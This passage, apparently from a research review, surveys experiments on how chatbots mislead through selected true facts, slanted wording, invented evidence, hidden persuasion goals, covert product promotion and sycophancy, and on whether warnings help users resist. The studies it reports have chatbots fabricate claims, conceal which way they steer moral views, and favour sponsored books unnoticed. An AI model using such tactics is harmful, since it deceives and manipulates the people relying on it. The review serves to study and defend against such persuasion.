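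The truth-constraint experiment does not isolate selection either, because 5.9 percent of the model's supporting claims were still false. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is roughly one false claim every one or two conversations, and a single striking falsehood could have a large effect. Claims counted as false only if the fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100, so the 5.9 percent excludes some doubtful claims. The researchers did not measure which facts the model left out, and the model's confident tone may explain some of the persuasion.

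Participants also knew less about the sender than did receivers in the urn game, who knew that the sender wanted them to guess red. The consent form warned participants that information might be inaccurate, but the procedure Costello and colleagues describe does not include telling them beforehand that the model would argue for one side. Someone who believes a chatbot is neutral has good reason to treat its facts as representative. The rise in belief may therefore reflect a mistaken view of the chatbot as neutral, as well as selection neglect.

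Participants did not seem to notice any bias. In the experiments without the truth constraint, they rated the model as about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the theory. They also thought its arguments for the theory were stronger and contained more new information than its arguments against it.

After the model had argued for a theory, participants talked with a second chatbot that rebutted the model's false claims. In the experiment where GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, this lowered belief in the theory by 15.4 points, to below where it had started. If the model had used only accurate claims, the second chatbot would have had to supply the missing context instead of rebutting falsehoods.

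### Persuaders who are free to lie

The truth-constraint result comes from one model released in 2024. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models on 1,272 people, but allowed all of them to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
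| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused to take part. Of the three models that complied, the one that made the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most, which fits the idea that lies add little to persuasion. But the models differ in many other ways, and these results cannot show how persuasive any of them would be if limited to true claims.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether persuaders mislead people without lying. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The adviser was a language model or, in some conversations, another participant. The models' instructions explicitly allowed them to give false information.

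Another language model then sorted all 3,563 conversations by the persuaders' tactics and found false statements in 51 percent of them. Statements that were technically true but pointed toward the wrong answer were less common, and only 51 conversations (1.4 percent) contained them without any false statements.

These persuaders had no reason to limit themselves to the truth, so a persuader who cannot lie might still mislead people often. For many of the questions, few true facts also supported the wrong answer. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the adviser had to argue that it reaches half its tenth-day size on day 5, although the correct answer is day 9. Language models gave up this position in 54 percent of conversations. A selective persuader has more true facts to choose from when the subject is a conspiracy theory or a political question.

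Misleading statements are also hard to recognize. Two human coders scored 0.36 for agreement on which statements were misleading, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The median for other tactics was 0.62. Some conversations that misled people without lying may therefore have gone unnoticed. If trained coders struggle to agree on which statements are misleading, ordinary users will probably miss many of them.

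Feedback made a large difference, as it did in the secret-number game. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model discuss four questions with participants, then argue against a correct answer they had confidently given to another question. The model had been right about all four earlier questions with some participants and wrong about all four with others.

| Adviser's earlier answers | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
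|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was unreliable. In an earlier experiment, people whose adviser had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Someone who receives selected evidence and thinks the adviser is merely careless will not know in which direction to correct.

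### The same facts in a more flattering form

Companies that deploy chatbots may give them ordinary goals, such as selling insurance or keeping employees happy. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how goals like these affect what language models write. JANUS is a set of 160 invented scenarios in which someone has to make a decision. Each comes with six facts that the model is to treat as true, three that favor the choice an institution wants and three that count against it.

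The researchers tested 12 versions of various models. Each wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another in an institutional role, with a goal such as increasing enrollment in a health plan. Both times, the model received the same facts in the same order.

| | Effect of giving the model a goal |
|---|---|
| Unfavorable facts included | Fell from 99.6% to 98.5% |
| Favorable facts included | Fell from 99.3% to 98.9% |
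| Share of text about favorable facts | Rose by about 3 percentage points |
| How often a favorable fact came before an unfavorable one | Rose by about 11 percentage points |
| Wording, from −1 (hurts the goal) to 1 (helps it) | Rose by 0.20 |

The change in the wording score was equivalent to one in five mentions of a fact going from neutral to favorable. In one scenario, a family was considering a health plan with an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 and no coverage outside its network except in listed emergencies. The neutral summary warned that these features made costs unpredictable. The version written to increase enrollment described the maximum as "just $8,900" and the emergency exception as a "safety net". Both summaries mentioned all six facts, but the second also claimed without support that the network restriction kept premiums low.

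Changes like these sometimes make a summary more misleading. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair had been written with a goal. They judged the version with a goal more misleading 56 percent of the time for the 25 pairs with the largest measured changes, and 14 percent of the time for the 25 pairs with the smallest. Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

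The models in JANUS could have left out unfavorable facts, as human senders often do, but they hardly ever did. The bias in their truthful summaries came from how they presented the facts they included. A reader who checked only for missing facts would therefore have found almost nothing wrong, and thinking harder about unseen evidence would not have helped.

But the models had little need to leave anything out, since six short facts fit easily into a summary. In the urn game's terms, K was at least as large as N. A chatbot answering a question about immigration or diet has thousands of relevant facts to choose from and must omit nearly all of them. The same goal that led models to put favorable facts first might then lead them to include only favorable ones, but JANUS does not test this. Its results are a reason to check for biased order and wording as well as omissions.

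When the researchers also told two small models to cover every fact and not soften or exaggerate any, the change in wording fell by about two thirds. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. The field mattered more, since most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios but much more in scenarios about finance, the media and the workplace.

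### Choosing facts for a particular listener

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader has to disclose some facts and withhold others. The listener chooses one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect three outcomes, including the speed of AI development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener starts with only five.

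Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener initially prefers C and is missing four facts. Learning two particular facts would lead the listener to choose A, but learning all four would lead them to choose B. The persuader therefore has to disclose some of the facts and withhold others.

In the first experiment, the listener was a computer program designed as a naive receiver. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In some games the persuaders could see the listener's information and preferences, and in others they had to ask about them.

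| Persuader | Listener | Won when listener's knowledge and preferences were visible | Won when they were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Program | 65% | 6% |
| People | Program | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | People | 66% | 51% |
| People | People | 35% | 34% |

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5 percent of the time. The model was therefore quite good at choosing a misleading selection of facts when it had a full description of the listener, but poor at finding out what it needed to know.

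The lower half of the table comes from a second experiment, in which people replaced the program and earned a bonus for choosing well according to preferences the researchers assigned them. This time o3 did well even when it could not see what the listener knew and wanted, but selected facts explain little of this success. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after the same disclosures. By that measure, o3 would have won only 17 percent of the games where it had a description of the listener and 2 percent of those where it did not.

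The difference arose partly because the program never switched between proposals that looked equally good, while people sometimes switched to the one the persuader wanted. Persuaders also wrote their own messages, so they could use rhetoric as well as facts. In some conversations, o3's messages seemed aimed at changing the listener's values, for instance by arguing that strict safety controls often hide problems.

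In a third experiment, listeners acted on their own preferences, and o3 won 17 of the 18 games in which it could see those preferences. The sample is very small, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the games they collected because listeners' first choices did not match their stated preferences. Even so, the program would rarely have made the choices that people made in this experiment.

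In the second experiment, o3 disclosed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did. Disclosing more is risky when the listener responds only to the facts, because each extra fact might reveal why B is better. But o3 still persuaded people, perhaps because chatbots that offer more facts tend to be more convincing, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with political issues.

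## Warning people that a chatbot may select its facts

Because a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, researchers have tested whether it helps to warn them before the conversation starts.

### A short warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their political attitudes, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges and then rated their attitudes again. The chatbot argued against their initial view, or in a random direction if they started near the middle. Some participants first read a warning that language models make honest mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way".

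In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Their attitude score combined four ratings with their choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. One group read the general warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

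| | Effect on attitude change, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| 15 questions, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| 15 questions, general warning and direction | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |
| Both experiments combined | −2.06 | −3.40 to −0.73 |

Orchinik and Rand also report the combined effect as a 48.1 percent reduction in attitude change, with a confidence interval from 36.8 to 59.5 percent. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction of 2.06 points is about a quarter of the average shift. The two figures differ because attitudes moved much more on some topics than on others. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of appeal, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

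The 8.42-point change among unwarned people also overstates how much the chatbot persuaded them. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot was pushing them in that same direction. Warned and unwarned people should drift equally, so comparing them is still fair. But if some of the 8.42 points came from drift, the warning may have prevented more than 48 percent of the actual persuasion.

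Naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference. Participants could probably tell which side it was on from its first message. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit, since each estimate was uncertain by more than three points either way.

### A label compared with a statement of purpose

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They chose issues on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and gave the model the same instructions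 as in that study, which were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing the goal.

One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card with the added sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." This version also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and explained that it would use facts and expert opinions. The chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen.

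| Notice | Average move toward the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and statement of purpose | 6.3 |

After adjusting for initial attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. Even without it, 98 percent realized that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

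Compared with no notice, the statement of purpose reduced attitude change by 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). In points, this is over three times the effect of Orchinik and Rand's warning, but the proportional reductions were similar. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered. About a fifth of the people who saw the statement did not correctly recall it afterward, so it probably had a larger effect on those who took it in.

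An AI fact-checker rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the statement did not work by helping people spot lies. People who discounted what it told them were mostly discounting true information.

### Labels in a bookshop

Labels did much less to protect shoppers in the experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a catalog of 5,495 titles. A fifth of the books on display, picked at random, were sponsored. Some participants used a search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five language models.

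| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some products. Together with the labels, it reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The two groups also came from separate studies in January and February 2026, so differences between the participants may have affected the result.

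The contrast with the political experiments may be smaller than it looks, though the best estimate is still that the warning and labels helped little. Telling the chatbot to promote sponsored books raised their share by 34.4 points over neutral descriptions. The warning and labels removed about 17 percent of that increase, but a reduction of 15.2 points would have removed 44 percent, close to the reductions for political attitudes.

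### Why the results differ

Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Much of the chatbot's persuasion seems to have come from how it described the other books, which it gave caveats or flat, brief descriptions. The more it did this, the more likely shoppers were to choose a sponsored book. Shoppers can't learn from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot is giving the other four faint praise.

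A more specific notice may therefore work better. Consistent with this, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that people moved an average of 3.3 points toward a chatbot's intended belief when an interface exposed the chatbot's manipulative tactics, compared with 15.3 points without it.

The way researchers measured persuasion may matter as well. Suppose a shopper would rate each of five books 5 out of 10, and the chatbot's pitch raises the sponsored one to 8. If a warning halves the effect of the pitch, the rating falls to 6.5, but the shopper still chooses that book. Researchers measuring attitudes would find that the warning had halved persuasion, while researchers measuring purchases would find no effect.

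Shoppers also had less reason to resist. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep their old opinion, but a shopper still has to pick a book. Because the computer chose the sponsored books at random, they were no worse than the others on average, and a poor choice did little harm.

Warnings may also be less effective when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behavior as justified. Some saw a banner explaining that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but the banner did not reliably reduce their conviction that they were in the right. The most explicit banner, which also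 mentioned harm to relationships, reduced that conviction by 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02.

One possible explanation is that the warning gave most people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments a reason to keep the view they already held, while in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues it gave them a reason to doubt a welcome conclusion. This is uncertain because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that people's initial support for a policy changed how much the statement of purpose made them argue back.

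### Correction or blanket distrust

A warning could lead people to allow for the facts a chatbot left out, or to be more skeptical of everything it says. The second reaction would also weaken the effect of balanced advice. The two reactions are hard to distinguish in an experiment where every chatbot tries to persuade, because both reduce how much people's attitudes change.

The urn game illustrates the difference. Suppose half of all chatbots show three balls at random, and the other half show the three out of 50 that most favor red. The receiver knows this but not which kind of chatbot they face. Three As should make the receiver suspect selection, since a random draw seldom produces them. Two As and a D should not, because a chatbot choosing from 50 balls would almost always have a third ball that favors red more than the D. The table gives the receiver's estimate of the chance that the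 urn is red.

| Receiver | After three As | After two As and a D |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every message at face value | 99% | 82% |
| Corrects for selection | 55% | 82% |
| Discounts every message by half | 75% | 66% |

A receiver who discounts everything by half does better than a naive receiver after three As but worse after the mixed message. In an experiment that showed people only three As, both the second and third receivers would count as successes.

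To test whether a warning makes people correct for selection or distrust everything a chatbot says, researchers could randomly assign people to a warning or no warning, and to a balanced or selective chatbot, without telling them which kind of chatbot they had. If people correct for selection, the warning should reduce the selective chatbot's influence and leave the balanced one's mostly intact. If they distrust everything, it should reduce the influence of both.

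The experiment would also need a standard for how much people should change their views. Enke could test his reminder about hidden draws by comparing participants' answers with the right ones. For political questions, researchers could instead compare participants with people who had read the evidence on both sides, like the jurors in Brenner and colleagues' experiments.

None of the experiments in this section used this full design, but some offer partial evidence. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 after their warning (confidence interval: a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). They take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But trust is a poor guide to influence. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, trust fell but the chatbot's influence did not measurably change. People might also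 keep trusting AI in general while discounting a balanced political answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning rather than more skeptical.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found some signs of correction. People who saw the statement of purpose were more likely to report looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of information that contradicted them. Correcting for a one-sided case requires thinking of such contrary information. In their messages, 15.5 percent of those who saw the statement openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1 percent of those who didn't. But these people also felt colder toward the chatbot, and might have argued just as much with a balanced one.

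*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing discernment by varying the persuader's purpose. In the study, 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. No real money changed hands. The training reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 percent overall, and the chatbot's success rate was lower in all three situations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that participants seemed to resist persuasion in general, without distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

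Even the study's ethical chatbots gave unbalanced advice. The one that recommended hotels favored certain "featured" ones, and people who had done the training rated it as more truthful than untrained people did.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a warning can weaken good advice. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their political party, along with true information about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive.

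This warning reduced the correction of people's views by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The share who completely abandoned the mistaken view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Warned participants wrote and argued more, so arguing back does not by itself show that people are correcting well.

Another group read DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice, which said that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts and advised treating them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This notice had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand instead warned that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may select information. Their wording might have made people reject the economists' view too, so the two results together don't establish that a general warning protects people from selective persuasion without making them reject sound advice.

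## How far an honest but selective adviser could move moral views

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period after humanity is reasonably safe from catastrophe in which it would work out which moral views are right before making choices it cannot undo. People might rely on AI during this period. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses moral advisers that would start from a person's own stated values and work out what follows from them, using far more information than the person could process. Such an adviser could be completely truthful and still choose which considerations to mention. The effect of that choice depends on how far people's moral views move when they hear true but selected points. None of the experiments below measures exactly that, but several come close.

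### Five-minute conversations about wrongdoing

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

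If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to make the act seem less immoral, and if it was below 5, more immoral. Only 26 of the 47 had a conversation of the second kind.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot made the act seem worse | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot made the act seem less bad | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

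On a 100-point scale, the immediate shifts would be about 16 points toward strictness and 6 toward leniency, similar in size to the shifts chatbots produce in political attitudes.

Teng and colleagues say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but neither increase was statistically significant. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed also fell a little. After subtracting that drift, the shift toward leniency was 0.47 points both just after the conversation and two weeks later.

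The chatbot had less effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction just after the conversation, but two weeks later the overall effect was gone. When each direction was analysed separately, the only significant change was an increase in punishment ratings at two weeks for acts that the chatbot had made seem worse. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions did not target punishment. Some participants may also have changed what they meant by a 4 or a 7 without changing their minds about the act.

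The researchers instructed the chatbot to emphasize different considerations depending on which way it was steering people's moral views. To make an act seem worse, it was to emphasize foreseeable harm, duties that come with a role and alternatives the person had neglected. To make an act seem less bad, it was to emphasize motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. It was also to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was steering. These considerations can all be true of the same act, but the instructions did not forbid false statements, and the researchers did not check the chatbot's claims for accuracy.

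A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. A balanced discussion might have done the same, since people at either end of the scale have more to learn from the arguments against their view. The neutral conversations cannot rule this out because they did not mention the act.

As in the political experiments, extreme ratings may also have drifted toward the middle on their own. To check, Teng and colleagues looked separately at undiscussed acts with high and low first ratings. These ratings did not change significantly over five minutes, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the following two weeks, the high ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The difference between discussed and undiscussed acts therefore probably narrowed, which makes the lasting effect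 less certain than the immediate one.

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, which chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's influence, but ratings similar to those for a chat about pets are weak evidence of that.

### Chatbots committed to a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which bases morality on rules such as a ban on killing innocent people, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being.

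The researchers measured people's own leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm serves a greater good, and in the other ten a similar harm brings much less benefit. If a person rejects a share *r* of the harmful acts in the first group and a share *s* in the second, the standard formulas are:

utilitarian inclination = *s* − *r*

deontological inclination = *r* / (1 − (*s* − *r*))

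Someone who rejects half of the useful harms and nine tenths of the others has a utilitarian inclination of 0.4 and a deontological inclination of about 0.83 (0.5 / 0.6). The two measures are separate, so a person can become more utilitarian without becoming less deontological.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The table shows standardized scores, on which one point is roughly the standard deviation between participants.

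| Inclination | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was built on by more than 0.8 points, and 70 to 80 percent of the increase remained after two weeks. The experiment had no control group without a chatbot, but practice with the dilemmas can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

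Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. However, the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions. Also, 34 of the original 160 people did not complete all three sessions, and the final sample excludes them.

A second experiment tested whether the effect carried over to questions that the chatbot had not discussed. After judging the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and the legalization of assisted dying. This time, a control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot again made people more deontological, and more deontological people supported new policies less. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this shift lowered support for nearly all the policies, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point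 scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect on policy views through people's utilitarian inclinations.

These policy estimates are indirect. They combine the chatbot's effect on moral inclinations, measured in a randomized experiment, with a correlation between inclinations and policy views. People who reject harm in dilemmas may oppose new policies for some other reason, such as general caution. The experiment also had no follow-up, so it can't show whether any change in policy views lasted.

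### Whether selection caused the shifts

A chatbot that reasons from one moral theory will leave out considerations that matter under rival theories, but people may be responding to something other than the considerations it mentions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice on a moral dilemma, either with an argument or as a bare recommendation. Both kinds of advice influenced their judgments. The researchers suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the burden.

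Factual beliefs seem to depend more on the content of the argument than moral views do. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief by 11.0 points under ordinary instructions, 11.6 when limited to facts and only 3.8 when they used no facts. If moral views move partly because people defer to the adviser, some of the shift in the Hong Kong and GPT-4o experiments isn't due to selection neglect, and showing people the missing considerations would undo only part of the shift.

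Moral priorities can also shift when no one is trying to change them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice for someone facing an everyday dilemma while a language model supported their own reasoning. Their priorities temporarily moved toward personal concerns, although the model was not instructed to push them in any direction. Researchers who used a control group with no chatbot would count such a shift as persuasion.

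An experiment to isolate the effect of selection would need a fixed pool of considerations on both sides of a moral question, all checked for accuracy. One group would discuss the whole pool with a chatbot, and another would discuss only the considerations that favor one side. The chatbot would not give either group a recommendation. A third group would see the same one-sided selection but learn how the chatbot had chosen it.

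*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) comes close to the third condition. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, and then read fixed arguments against whichever judgment they had made. The researchers told participants that an AI had prepared counterarguments to both possible judgments and had not found their judgment to be wrong. A participant who understood this would know that receiving a counterargument was not evidence of a mistake. But the study does not compare selected arguments with a balanced set.

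### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether moral arguments also change what people do. They studied four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In one week of the course, about half of the students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, discussed the topic for 50 minutes, and had the option of watching an 11-minute video advocating vegetarianism. The others read an article by Peter Singer arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries.

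The researchers obtained receipts for food that students bought with their campus cards. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes how the researchers repeated the study in 2019 with three more classes. All students in these classes studied meat ethics, and they were compared with students outside the classes on what they bought. The table counts only purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks.

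| | 2017 classes | 2019 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43%, against 29% of the charity group | 54%, up from 37% before |
| Purchases with meat, students taught meat ethics | 52% before, 45% after | 51% before, 42% after |
| Purchases with meat, comparison students | 52% before, 52% after | 52% before, 53% after |

Few if any students became vegetarians. Many seem to have cut back a little.

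The 2019 study addressed doubts about whether the teaching assistants or the video had caused the first study's results. All the teaching assistants who taught meat ethics in 2017 were vegetarians, so students might have been following their example. In 2019 most were not, and their students reduced meat purchases by about as much. Only half of the 2019 discussion groups watched the video, and students who didn't watch it changed their opinions just as much. The video may have had more effect on meat purchases, which fell from 30 to 21 percent with it and from 30 to 25 percent without it, counting purchases of any size. This difference is uncertain because the receipts came from only 113 students.

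The reading and the video made only the case against meat, but the teaching assistants presented both sides and encouraged debate. Most students had probably also heard arguments about vegetarianism before. The shift of 14 to 17 percentage points therefore can't all be due to selection, and some of it may be the result of learning.

Students' opinions also explained little of what they bought. In 2017, the correlation between thinking that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat was only −0.13. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap in three randomized experiments, where a 20-minute film changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* found that videos did affect real meal choices, but its two experiments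 had only 39 and 102 students, and the effect was weaker in the larger one.

The Riverside effect lasted at least several weeks with no sign of fading, but the receipts did not cover a long enough period to show whether it lasted longer. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante followed 215 students at Occidental College for an academic year after a class on the climate and health effects of meat. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level. However, the Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a summary of the same study, reports that the effect remained significant all year. Changes in moral outlook may also partly fade. Faunalytics' *Teen Attitudes And Ethics On Animal Experimentation* describes a workshop on animal ethics that made teenagers more utilitarian, but the effect had partly worn off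 six months later.

The charity article was just as one-sided, but it did not have the intended effect. Students who read it were less inclined to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than those who had studied meat (−0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have resented the argument, or realized how hard it would be to follow. A true but one-sided case can therefore fail, or even backfire, when people don't welcome its conclusion.

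### What could make the effect larger

The rest of this comparison is inference from experiments on other questions. First, receivers in the secret-number game learned to distrust silence once they saw the withheld numbers, but nobody announces the right answer to a moral question, so someone who adopts a mistaken moral view may never find out. Experience can correct some of the factual beliefs behind a moral view, such as what a policy will do, but it can't settle how much those effects should matter.

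People also don't know how many considerations an adviser has to choose from. Receivers in the urn game did know the number, and still discounted too little. On a familiar question, such as eating meat, most people can recall an argument for the other side. But a long reflection would probably also deal with unfamiliar questions, where people might get most of their arguments from the adviser and so have trouble imagining what it had left out.

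An instruction to say only true things may restrict a moral adviser less than it restricted the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories, because both sides of many moral disputes have plenty of true points. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims suggest together. A fact-checker can assess a claim about how chickens live, but not a claim that their suffering matters more than human enjoyment.

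Repetition could matter more than any single conversation. After seeing three As chosen from 50 balls, the average receiver thought the urn was twice as likely to be red as yellow, far below the face value of 91 to 1. If the sender had thousands of balls and the receiver kept treating As the same way, ten As would raise the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91 percent. The right answer would still be 50 percent, because a sender with that many balls could show ten As from either urn. Partial discounting would therefore slow a selective adviser without stopping it. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because real people might become suspicious after hearing the same side ten times, and moral considerations overlap more than draws from an urn do.

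Finally, many people might consult the same adviser. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, including the selective presentation of facts, can add up to significant influence. Suppose people's views on a moral question follow a bell curve centered on 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If one adviser moves everyone up by 5 points, the share above the midpoint rises from 50 to 58 percent. If people used many advisers that leaned in different directions, most of the shifts would cancel out in the average.

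### What could make it smaller

Most people already hold moral convictions, and a strong conviction limits how far a few selected points can move them, unless they take those points at face value. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that an urn is yellow and sees three As that the sender chose from 50 balls. A sophisticated receiver would remain about 99 percent sure, and a receiver with the average discount from the experiment would still be 98 percent sure. A completely naive receiver would think red and yellow almost equally likely.

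Firm moral views do not protect people from an adviser that selects facts to please them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that reports only true data but always picks the item that best supports what the user already seems to believe, and finds that it can still validate a false belief. A moral adviser of this kind would make people more certain of the views they started with, which could push them further apart rather than toward one conclusion.

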